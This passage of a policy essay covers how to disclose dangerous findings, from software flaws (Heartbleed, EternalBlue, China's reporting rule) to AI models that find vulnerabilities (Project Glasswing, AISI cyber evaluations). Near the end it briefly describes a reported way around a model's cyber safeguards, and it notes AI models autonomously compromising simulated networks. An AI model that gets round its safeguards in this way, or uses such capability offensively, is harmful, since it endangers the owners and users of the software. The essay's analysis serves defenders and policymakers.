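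But some safety work reduces a danger without making models generally more capable. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data of several small models. The models did about as well as before on unrelated tasks, and they resisted relearning the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on texts about biological threats. This is good evidence that developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of models, at least small ones, even after releasing them for anyone to download. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so the filtering had removed the knowledge but not the general skill. A much more capable model might also work out some of what was missing.

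*Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, suggests a way to tell the two kinds of work apart. They compared many models' scores on safety tests with the models' general ability. Scores on some tests, including a popular one for truthfulness, rose so closely with general ability that a company could improve them just by building a stronger model. Scores on tests for other problems, such as telling users what they want to hear, did not improve in this way. Researchers who want to avoid speeding up the race could concentrate on those problems, although a correlation across past models doesn't prove that a new method will have no commercial use.

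Even safety research that doesn't directly improve capabilities can change how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model, better safety research leads companies to speed up, while in Fudenberg and Koh's it makes mutual restraint easier. Neither model shows what real companies would do. There is good evidence that particular safety methods and tests are dual-use, but no comparable evidence that safety research as a whole does more to accelerate AI than to make it safe.

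The rules for intrusion software suggest that researchers should ask who should receive a dangerous result before they ask whether to publish it. A company that can fix the problem has an obvious claim to the details. If the problem is a flaw in a program, that company is usually the program's maker. If a model has a dangerous skill, its developer can restrict that model, but it cannot fix a rival's model with the same skill or recall an open-weight one.

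## Publishing or keeping secret a software flaw

Someone who finds a vulnerability can tell nobody, tell the program's maker, publish it, sell it or give it to a government. Many makers pay a "bug bounty" to people who report flaws. However, Herr, Schneier and Morris note in *Taking Stock* (2017) that buyers who want to break into computers will almost always pay more, and some brokers have advertised millions of dollars for a way into Apple's phones. Telling nobody takes no effort, but it leaves the flaw in every copy of the program for somebody else to find.

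Full disclosure means publishing all the details immediately, sometimes with a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. It became popular in the 1990s, when researchers got tired of waiting for makers to fix flaws they had reported privately. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder tells the maker first and publishes only after a fix or an agreed deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days.

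### One flaw from discovery to repair

The Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL, a free library that a large share of websites used to encrypt their traffic. An attacker could make a server send back pieces of its memory, which might contain passwords or the server's secret key. A programmer introduced the flaw by mistake, and it stayed in released versions for about two years. During that time, anyone who found it could have used it with little risk of being noticed, and investigators never established whether anybody did.

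Neel Mehta of Google reported the Heartbleed flaw to the OpenSSL team on 1 April 2014. A Finnish company, Codenomicon, found it independently within days. Google and a few other companies repaired their own servers before most owners knew about the flaw. On 7 April the OpenSSL team announced it and published a fix. Owners could now repair their servers, but attackers who had never heard of the flaw could also read about it. Within about a day, someone had used it to steal some 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency.

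After that, safety depended on how quickly owners installed the fix. Robert Graham, a security researcher, scanned the internet and found about 600,000 vulnerable servers just after the announcement, 318,000 a month later and 309,000 a month after that. Owners fixed nearly half of the servers in the first month but hardly any of the rest in the second.

A maker can't avoid this problem by releasing a fix unannounced, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. They still need time to write an exploit. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) found that the professionals it studied took a median of 22 days, though almost a third of their exploits took a week or less. An owner who installs updates within days therefore has a good chance of staying ahead. This is much harder for a power station than for a phone. A later RAND report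 found that makers release minor updates every 20 days on average for phones but only every 178 days for industrial control systems.

### The case for publication

Supporters of publication argue that attackers may find the flaw anyway, that software makers fix it faster under pressure, and that users can act on the information.

Attackers exploit some flaws before anyone discloses them. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras searched records from 11 million computers and identified 18 such flaws, which had been under attack for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Keeping such a flaw secret protects its users only from attackers who don't yet know about it. But there may be many of them, since the same study found that attacks rose by up to 100,000 times after disclosure. These later attackers go after almost anyone, rather than the few valuable targets that early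 attackers tend to choose.

The argument about pressure starts from the maker's incentives. A repair takes staff time and an announcement embarrasses the company, while a flaw that customers don't know about does it very little harm. The legal scholar Peter Swire later distinguished two motives for secrecy. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises his argument that a firm may keep information secret because secrecy improves security or because it helps the firm against competitors. A maker that is protecting its competitive position will often claim to be protecting security.

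The evidence mostly supports the argument that disclosure makes software makers fix flaws faster. Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010) compared how quickly makers released patches before and after flaws became public. At any given moment, disclosure made a maker that had not yet fixed a flaw nearly two and a half times as likely to release the patch. Project Zero, which gives makers a deadline before it publishes a flaw, reported that they took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it sent them in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. This is weaker evidence, because Project Zero had no comparison group without a deadline and makers may have improved for other reasons. Neither result favours immediate publication over a deadline, since a deadline also puts pressure on the maker.

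Users can sometimes protect themselves before a fix exists, for example by switching off the faulty feature or disconnecting a machine. This works best for organisations with security staff. Most people can do little except wait for an update, and Graham's scans suggest that many server owners don't install one even when it is available.

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Eric Rescorla doubted that finding and publishing flaws was worthwhile. If a large program contains thousands of flaws, an attacker who loses one can look for another, so each repair adds little safety, while publication reliably brings attacks on everyone who hasn't installed the fix. Specialists disagree about the number of flaws. According to Ablon and Bogart, Schneier believed they were plentiful, while the security expert Dan Geer thought there were few enough for the American government to buy them all. If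 Geer was right, steady repair would eventually make a program safe. Rescorla's argument is stronger for old, complicated programs than for small ones, and it counts more against looking for flaws than against reporting those already found.

### When secrecy helps

Computer experts often say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, presented a model meant to explain how both could be right. It compares how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases:

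| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source: publish | Information sharing: tell only the defenders who need to know |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain: disclosure hardly matters | Military: keep it secret |

The location of a minefield is an example of the military case. An enemy who learns it can walk around the mines, while outsiders can tell the army little about where to put them. The secret also lasts, because each attempt to find the mines is slow and may kill the searcher.

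Software is different because somebody with a copy of a program can attack it thousands of times without anyone noticing, learn from each failure and tell others what worked. Swire's variable L stands for how much an attacker learns from each attack. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) mentions his example of surveillance, where secrecy helps the eavesdropper a great deal. A person who doesn't know that someone is listening learns nothing from each recorded call, so the method keeps working. L is much higher for software, so hiding a flaw usually works only for a while. Outside programmers can also help to repair the flaw, while soldiers can't expect such help from strangers.

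A flaw can move from one case to another once it has a fix. Before then, the details help both the maker and attackers a lot, so the flaw belongs in the information-sharing case, which favours telling only the maker. After the maker releases the fix, attackers can work out much of the flaw for themselves, so publishing the details helps them less. Coordinated disclosure follows this change fairly closely.

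Swire rated his variables as high or low without giving numbers. The most important missing number is how often someone else finds a flaw that its first finder has kept secret.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Ablon and Bogart studied the records of a private research group that had collected more than 200 exploits for zero-days between 2002 and 2016. They checked which of the flaws had since become public, and estimated that a flaw stayed unknown for 6.9 years on average. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the stockpile.

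Herr and colleagues counted how often two separate parties reported the same serious flaw to the software's maker. This happened to 12.7 per cent of the 2,679 flaws they studied, with rates of 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for the Android phone system. The first version of their study, in July 2017, gave a higher range of 15 to 20 per cent a year, which Naked Security and others reported. They lowered the estimate in October after discovering that many supposed duplicates in Chrome's records came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting twice.

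Suppose an agency keeps 100 flaws for 6.9 years, and each year outsiders find the same share of those that are still secret. At 5.7 per cent, the number left is 100 × 0.943^6.9, or about 67, so others have found a third. At 15 per cent, the number left is only 33. The results for the different figures are:

| Assumption | Flaws found by others after 6.9 years |
|---|---|
| 5.7% a year (Ablon and Bogart's yearly figure) | 33 of 100 |
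| 12.7% a year (Herr and colleagues' revised total, treated as a yearly rate) | 61 of 100 |
| 15% a year (low end of their first version) | 67 of 100 |
| Ablon and Bogart's survival curve | 63 of 100 |

The first and last rows come from the same study but differ by almost a factor of two. Ablon and Bogart got their 6.9-year average from a curve that assumes a constant risk of discovery. That average implies a yearly risk of about 13.5 per cent, with about 63 per cent of flaws public by 6.9 years. In a separate estimate that doesn't assume a constant risk, half of the flaws are public after 5.07 years.

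One likely reason for the gap is that 5.7 per cent is the median of yearly figures that varied widely, so a few years with many discoveries hardly affect it. The lifetime estimate also covers only 127 exploits and excludes flaws in abandoned products that nobody will ever fix. An agency planning to keep a flaw secret for several years should probably rely on the survival curve, which makes secrecy look considerably riskier than the 5.7 per cent figure does.

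It is also doubtful that 12.7 per cent is a steady yearly rate. In Chrome, 6.9 per cent of flaws had a second finder within a month, 9.5 per cent within three months and 10.2 per cent within a year. The share levels off partly because a second finder has little reason to report a flaw after the maker has fixed it. Criminals don't report their discoveries, so the true share is probably higher.

The two studies also looked at different kinds of flaws. Herr and colleagues took theirs from popular open-source programs, where many people use similar tools to find flaws for bounties. Ablon and Bogart's flaws had all led to exploits, about 60 per cent of them for closed systems, mostly Microsoft's. Their professional finders may have looked in places that ordinary researchers did not. The blogger hboeck pointed out that the results could also be biased because companies can choose to share their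 records only if the findings are likely to suit them. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Logan Brown, whose company sells exploits, said that in his experience the average lifetime was nearer one year.

Neither study measured how often a foreign agency finds the same flaw and keeps it secret too, which is what a government most needs to know. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* explains that critics of secrecy worry about this case, but Ablon and Bogart counted flaws that became public. Both studies were also done before AI models began finding software flaws in large numbers. In 2017, both research teams already thought people were more likely to find the same flaws if they searched with the same tools.

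### Why governments keep flaws

Suppose an agency tells software makers about 100 flaws, only six of which a rival knows. The agency loses 100 ways into foreign computers to deprive the rival of six. A government that thinks mainly about spying or war will see this as a poor trade, even though every user of the software gains. If the rival knows 60 of the flaws, disclosure does much more to protect the government's own citizens. The less often rivals find the same flaws, the more tempted each state is to keep its own secret, and each has reason to suspect that the other is doing the same.

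Maintaining a stock of secret flaws also takes continual work, because other people find them and makers change their software. The later RAND report estimated that an American programme would need $125 million to $375 million over five years to maintain at least five working cyber weapons, or $5 million to $15 million per weapon each year if it maintained exactly five. Disclosing a flaw can make one weapon useless, but the state can still find other flaws.

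The American government decides which software flaws to keep secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. According to the law firm Wiley's *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*, the process covers flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known. The agency that finds one sends a description to a secretariat. Other agencies can then claim an interest, or "equity", in the outcome, and a board weighs the flaw's value for spying or police work against the danger to everyone who uses the software. If the board members can't agree, they vote. Once a year, they review the flaws they have kept secret.

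Inside Privacy notes that the National Security Agency (NSA), which looks for flaws to use in spying, runs the secretariat. This gives an interested party a central role, though other agencies also sit on the board. A larger gap is that the rules let agencies honour agreements with the people who sell them flaws. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into a dead gunman's iPhone and said it could not put the flaw through the process, because it had bought the tool without the technical details. The first public figures, released in 2025, show 39 disclosures in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten flaws that the government had previously decided to keep secret. The government did not publish the number it still held, so outsiders cannot tell how often it chooses secrecy.

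The White House published the charter in November 2017, after the government had lost control of classified hacking tools and others had used them in large attacks, as The Washington Times (2017) reported. The best known was EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in the file-sharing system of Microsoft Windows. Former officials told the *Washington Post* that the agency had used it for more than five years. The agency warned Microsoft only after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later.

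On 12 May a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue, an exploit the American government had kept secret, to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It encrypted their files and demanded payment, and English hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. In June another program, NotPetya, used the same exploit and caused damage that the White House later estimated at $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

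The fix was already 59 days old when WannaCry appeared, so slow installation was an important cause of the damage. But if the NSA had told Microsoft years earlier, owners would have had years to install the fix, and many would have replaced their machines by then. The case also shows a weakness in using rediscovery rates to justify secrecy. Somebody stole the finished exploit along with many others, which could have happened even if no rival could have found the flaw independently.

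### China's reporting rule

China's government went further and required companies to report flaws to it within 48 hours of discovering them. Three agencies issued the rule in July 2021, and it took effect that September (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023, *Sleight of hand*). Lostri, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) describe reporting as a duty on researchers, but the duty falls on suppliers of network products, according to the law firm Garrigues and a later report from the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation. Suppliers must report to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The rule only encourages independent researchers to report there, but it forbids them to disclose unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

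Makers can rarely fix a flaw in two days. If a maker takes 52 days, the average Project Zero reported for 2021, the ministry knows about the unfixed flaw for about 50 of them. It could use that time to warn hospitals and power companies, which is the defensive case for such a rule. Chinese intelligence officers could also use the flaw to break into foreign computers.

According to The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’*, the Atlantic Council found that the Chinese government passes the flaws reported to it to state-sponsored hackers. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the reporting rule had probably contributed to a rise in China's use of zero-days. It is harder to prove that a particular attack began with a report to the ministry, since skilled hackers could have found the same flaw themselves. In December 2021, Chinese media reported that the ministry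 had suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months. One of the company's engineers had found a very serious flaw in Log4j, a program used by servers around the world. The company had followed the usual standards of coordinated disclosure by first telling the American foundation that maintains Log4j, but it had not promptly told the ministry.

From May 2022, the United States tightened its own export regulations, placing what Linklaters' *US-China Tech* calls a substantial limit on China's access to information about vulnerabilities. A company that operates in both countries may therefore have to report a flaw to a Chinese ministry while American law restricts what it can share. Each government has a reason to protect its own networks, but these rules could leave defenders in both countries knowing less, which is typical of a security dilemma.

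### Why AI research may be different

AI researchers borrowed the language of software disclosure in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text. The company feared that people would use it to write fake news and reviews, so it held back the largest version and released the model in stages. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", an older name for coordinated disclosure. Two critics, students at Brown University, built and published their own copy to show that withholding the model was futile. One of them also made a comparison with computer security, noting that delays in disclosing software flaws often last only about a month.

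Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that both sides relied too much on the comparison. Publication helps attackers most if they are skilled enough to use a result but could not have discovered it themselves. It helps defenders if they learn something new from it and it leads to a solution they can afford and distribute. Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically.

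Disclosure helps defenders much less with locks than with software. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a method for working out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete solution was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, although he had behaved much as a software researcher would. Disclosure is even less useful to defenders in uranium enrichment, because a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

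Many harmful uses of AI exploit people's habits, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used an AI-generated voice to impersonate a chief executive over the phone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, and few would want to stop. Software that detects fake voices might help, but it could mean monitoring private calls and would sometimes flag real people. Detectors can also help attackers. The makers of Grover, an AI model that writes fake news, removed the articles their detector caught and found that the rest were harder to detect.

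Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave out the other benefits of open science, which may outweigh the harm. Their argument also doesn't apply to ordinary bugs in AI software, which makers can patch like any others. Fears that GPT-2 would be misused did not come true quickly. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, nine months after announcing it, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though this was a short trial of a model that was weak by later standards.

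They reject more firmly the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same result. A researcher who accepts it will almost always publish, and so will everyone else in the field. They advise researchers to ask what decision they would want all researchers to make. Szilard's failed plan to keep fission research private depended on physicists reasoning this way.

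## AI models that find software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic faced the disclosure problem with a whole model rather than a single flaw. Claude Mythos Preview was far better than the company's earlier models at finding vulnerabilities in widely used software, and could also write programs to exploit them. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but did not sell it openly. Through Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own code before other people had a comparable tool.

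Glasswing resembles coordinated disclosure, but Anthropic could not stop its rivals from building models with the same ability, so the plan could only give defenders more time. Its value depends on whether the right defenders had the model first, whether they could fix the flaws it found, and how soon others caught up.

### What the model found, and who checked

According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks. The company attributes the model's skill at finding software flaws to its general ability with code, so Anthropic could not simply leave that skill out.

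At launch, Anthropic claimed that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws in about a month, and that 99 per cent of them were still unfixed. It had not yet reported how many had been confirmed. The examples it published were impressive. They included the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a flaw in code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it, and several flaws in Linux that together gave an ordinary user complete control of a machine. The software's developers had already fixed all of these.

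Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Outsiders cannot check most of the partners' results, because publishing the details would help attackers.

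Anthropic had also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 as serious. Security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic's staff, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They found that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. More than a third of the checked warnings were therefore false or exaggerated.

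Independent evidence came from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that the model solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises and was the first to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the test does not show how Mythos would perform against a well-protected company.

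A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 in the earlier test, and completed a second simulation in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the increase from 3 to 6 could easily be luck, but no model had completed the second simulation before.

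Patrick Garrity, an analyst at VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, has sharply criticised Anthropic's claims. He recalls in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic offered so little evidence at launch that he wondered whether Glasswing was mostly marketing. By November he had traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of the 93,450 published that year. As far as he could tell, attackers had used only two of the 442.

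Garrity is right that the evidence at launch was thin, but his figures don't show that Mythos is harmless. Under coordinated disclosure, flaws are published late, and those published are only a small sample of what the model found. Attackers would also make little use of these flaws if disclosure were working as intended.

His evidence about quality is more troubling. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that sends findings to open-source projects that request them and leaves the projects to check whether the flaws are real. The developers of curl, a program that transfers data between computers, had published 34 of its reports. They judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, and had yet to assess the other nine. This is only one project, but it suggests that outside firms' 94 per cent confirmation rate may be a poor guide to the quality of unchecked reports.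 Anthropic had a reason to skip the checks, as people had reviewed only about 6,000 of some 29,000 candidate flaws, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

### Whether the right defenders had it first

Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 more organisations in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, from over 15 countries. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

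If only a few hundred organisations can have Mythos, this is a sensible way to choose them, because a fix at one large supplier protects all its customers. But the same announcement says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools. Even if only 100,000 needed them, the partners would make up 0.2 per cent of that number.

The organisations left out are also likely to have the weakest defences. A regional hospital with its own patient database doesn't qualify as critical to 100 million people, and probably has few security staff. Anthropic can't cover the gap by scanning everyone's software itself, because under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, it looks for flaws in closed software only with authorisation. Another objection is political, since a private company was deciding which countries'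 power stations to protect first.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), published on 21 August, announced that Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, would scan code for business customers. As The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) explains, these customers receive the findings but cannot use the model directly. This should make misuse harder. However, a customer who has an open-source library scanned would also learn about flaws that affect every other company using it, so Anthropic still has to consider who is requesting a scan.

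### Whether they could repair in time

On repair, Anthropic's own numbers are discouraging. It keeps a public dashboard of the flaws that its models find in open-source software. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the first figures in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November:

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
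|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number without one nearly tripled. Over these 164 days, reports grew by about 21 a day and patches by about three. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to deal with the reports still open in November, even if Anthropic sent no more.

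This estimate is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers don't announce. It sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, so some of those flaws aren't real, and others may be too minor to fix. Maintainers also seem to start with the worst flaws. In May they had patched 75 of the 530 that Anthropic counted as serious, or 14 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent of the rest. Most of the reports were also still within the usual 90-day deadline then, which helped explain why so few flaws had been patched, but that was a much weaker explanation by November.

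Garrity gives an even lower number of repairs, 217 out of 37,966 findings, and calls the result a "staggering failure". He took the 217 from Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, where most entries do not yet include the project's name, so the figure is hard to reconcile with the 629 on the dashboard. His comparison is also unfair to maintainers, because most of the 37,966 findings are candidates that Anthropic has not yet reported to them.

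Garrity also misreads the ledger's duplicates, which rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, as flaws that other people found and fixed while Anthropic waited. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of the company's own findings. Another 419 entries are marked as withdrawn. Some of them repeated a flaw that was already known, but Anthropic gives no separate total for these.

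Anthropic agrees with Garrity on the main point, though, and has said since May that people can't check, report and repair flaws as fast as its models find them. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

Many maintainers were already struggling. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a review of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which had only one or two maintainers. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that security messages to OpenSSL, the library that contained the Heartbleed flaw, rose from about nine a month to roughly 70. Curl's lead developer ended payments for bug reports in January because so many came from people using AI badly. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation says the main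 problem since the spring has been the number of genuine flaws. These take more work than worthless reports, which a maintainer can delete in minutes, because each flaw needs a fix and tests to make sure the fix doesn't break anything.

Companies that own their code have done much better at patching it. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security product patched over 2,100 flaws using one of its publicly available models. They could assign the repairs to their own staff, while an open-source fix usually has to wait for a volunteer. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times its usual number of patches. So the early access was most useful to organisations that already had engineers to fix the flaws.

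*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) relays a bleaker argument from the writer Drew Breunig. AISI got better results from Mythos when it spent more on running the model. If this continues, Breunig reasons, defenders must spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. The argument is plausible for a bank, which can afford the search. But the dashboard suggests that volunteers already have more flaws than they have time to fix, so spending more on discovery would lengthen their backlog.

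Governments and companies have started to pay for help with securing software. In July the American government announced a programme called Gold Eagle to collect reports of flaws and get them fixed. Anthropic created a $35 million fund for open-source security in August, and companies and foundations announced at least five projects of their own. It is too early to judge most of these, but they are at least aimed at the right problem. But a patch protects nobody until users install it, and many server owners did not install the patch for Heartbleed.

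### How long the lead lasted

AISI measures progress by the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, based on how long a human expert would take. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The newer estimate implies a nearly sixfold increase over a year, rather than a nearly threefold one.

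In May AISI reported that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded even the faster trend. Anthropic had announced Mythos five weeks earlier, on 7 April. The newer version of Mythos still did better than GPT-5.5, but OpenAI was clearly close. Under the usual disclosure rules, a software maker told of a flaw on 7 April would have had until 6 July to fix it. OpenAI had come close to matching Mythos in less than half that time.

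Anthropic had expected a longer lead, and in early June it still thought other companies would need another six to twelve months to build models as capable as Mythos. It may have meant models that match Mythos on all cyber tasks, in which case the AISI results don't refute its estimate.

OpenAI's progress shortened Anthropic's lead over competitors more than it shortened defenders' lead over attackers, because OpenAI can still refuse harmful requests. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control, so that kind of model is a greater danger to Glasswing. AISI estimated in July that two leading Chinese open-weight models lagged by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it between August and November 2026. In early November, 88 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no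 known patch.

The real lag could be longer, because Mythos was well above the trend and developers who trail the leaders may need more than the usual time to match such a jump. But a hostile government with its own skilled hackers doesn't have to wait for an open-weight model.

Anthropic also shortened defenders' lead itself. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for general release of a model like Mythos. Within ten days it was selling Fable 5, a public version of the same class of model. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Fable 5 passes certain questions about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model. If these safeguards hold, defenders keep most of their advantage, but Anthropic acknowledged that someone would probably find a general way around them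 eventually.

A head start of a few months is still valuable to an organisation that can use it. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws after a search that attackers with a similar tool could have run first. For a volunteer with a hundred open reports, those months may have brought mainly more work.

### Embargoes when many people have the same tool

Security researchers call the waiting period in coordinated disclosure an embargo. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, questioned embargoes on oss-security, a public mailing list about software flaws. His projects were constantly receiving reports of flaws from researchers using AI. He was tempted to assume that anyone else could easily find the same flaws, and to stop handling such reports under embargo.

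Stanley also feared that AI services would leak secrets. He wrote that their operators train models on customers' questions, so a maintainer who asks a chatbot to help fix an embargoed flaw might help another user discover it. He wondered whether shorter embargoes would reduce the danger, and thought maintainers should avoid AI help during an embargo. Walton (2026) replied in May, in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, but did not discuss embargoes. He quoted Anthropic's advice to use AI models to sort reports, remove duplicates and draft fixes, and added that projects doing this need very thorough tests.

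These two pieces of advice conflict because maintainers with far too many reports need the help that Stanley wanted them to refuse. They could run an open-weight model on their own computers or use a service that promises not to train on their questions, but either option costs money that many of them don't have.

Some evidence supports Stanley's suspicion that many people find the same flaws. In May Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained that the project's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. The rediscovery rates that Herr and colleagues found date from before such tools were common, and they could rise as more teams scan the same program. If each team has a 1 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw during the embargo, the chance that at least one of ten other teams finds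 it is about 10 per cent. With 100 teams, it is 63 per cent. If an AI model has already found the flaw, another team using the same model probably has a much better chance than 1 per cent.

Immediate publication still isn't the right answer, because it would inform all the attackers who had not found the flaw. A shorter embargo would be a reasonable compromise if software makers could fix the flaw before it ended. Large companies often can, but overloaded volunteers may need more time than before, while rediscovery by others leaves them less.

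Restricting a model can make embargoes more useful. If only Mythos can find a certain flaw, and only trusted organisations can use Mythos, outsiders are unlikely to find the flaw during the embargo. This protection ends when a comparable model becomes public, and it never covers the many flaws that ordinary models can find.

Embargoes also force outsiders to take a company's claims about its secret discoveries on trust, a weakness that Anthropic's ledger addresses. For each flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash and check it against the published one. This prevents the company from secretly rewriting a finding later. Until Anthropic releases the description, though, outsiders can't tell whether a hash represents a disastrous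 flaw or a false alarm.

### How restrictions changed the competition

OpenAI soon had its own restricted programmes, Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak. When it began to release GPT-6 Astra in September, it also restricted that model's cyber tools. OpenAI's restrictions made Anthropic's more useful, since Glasswing would have given defenders very little extra time if OpenAI had sold an equally capable model to everyone. Swire's distinction between two motives for secrecy applies here, because restricting a dangerous model protects the public but also lets a company advertise the model's power and build relationships with the largest customers. An outsider can't easily tell how much each motive contributed.

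On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used its export control powers to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without permission. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to switch off both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

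According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no specific reason, but officials seemed to be worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) mentions reports that Amazon and others had warned officials. Anthropic understood that the method mainly involved asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It argued that the flaws found this way were minor, and that public models such as GPT-5.5 could find them too. Anthropic had a commercial interest in defending its product, but if its account is accurate, the government objected to a request that defenders routinely make, and the safeguards could not reliably distinguish defenders from other users.

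About 100 American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the government lifted the remaining restrictions four days later. According to Ghaffary and Eastland, Anthropic had promised to address security risks and to work with officials on standards for future models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described the result as "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

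The order lasted 18 days and probably did little to slow foreign rivals, who train their own models and never had the files for Anthropic's. But it interrupted the work of defenders who used Mythos 5 and gave foreign organisations a reason not to depend on an American model for their security. It also affected OpenAI, which at the government's request first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved. No general law let officials decide who could use a new model, but for a few weeks they had much of that power in practice.

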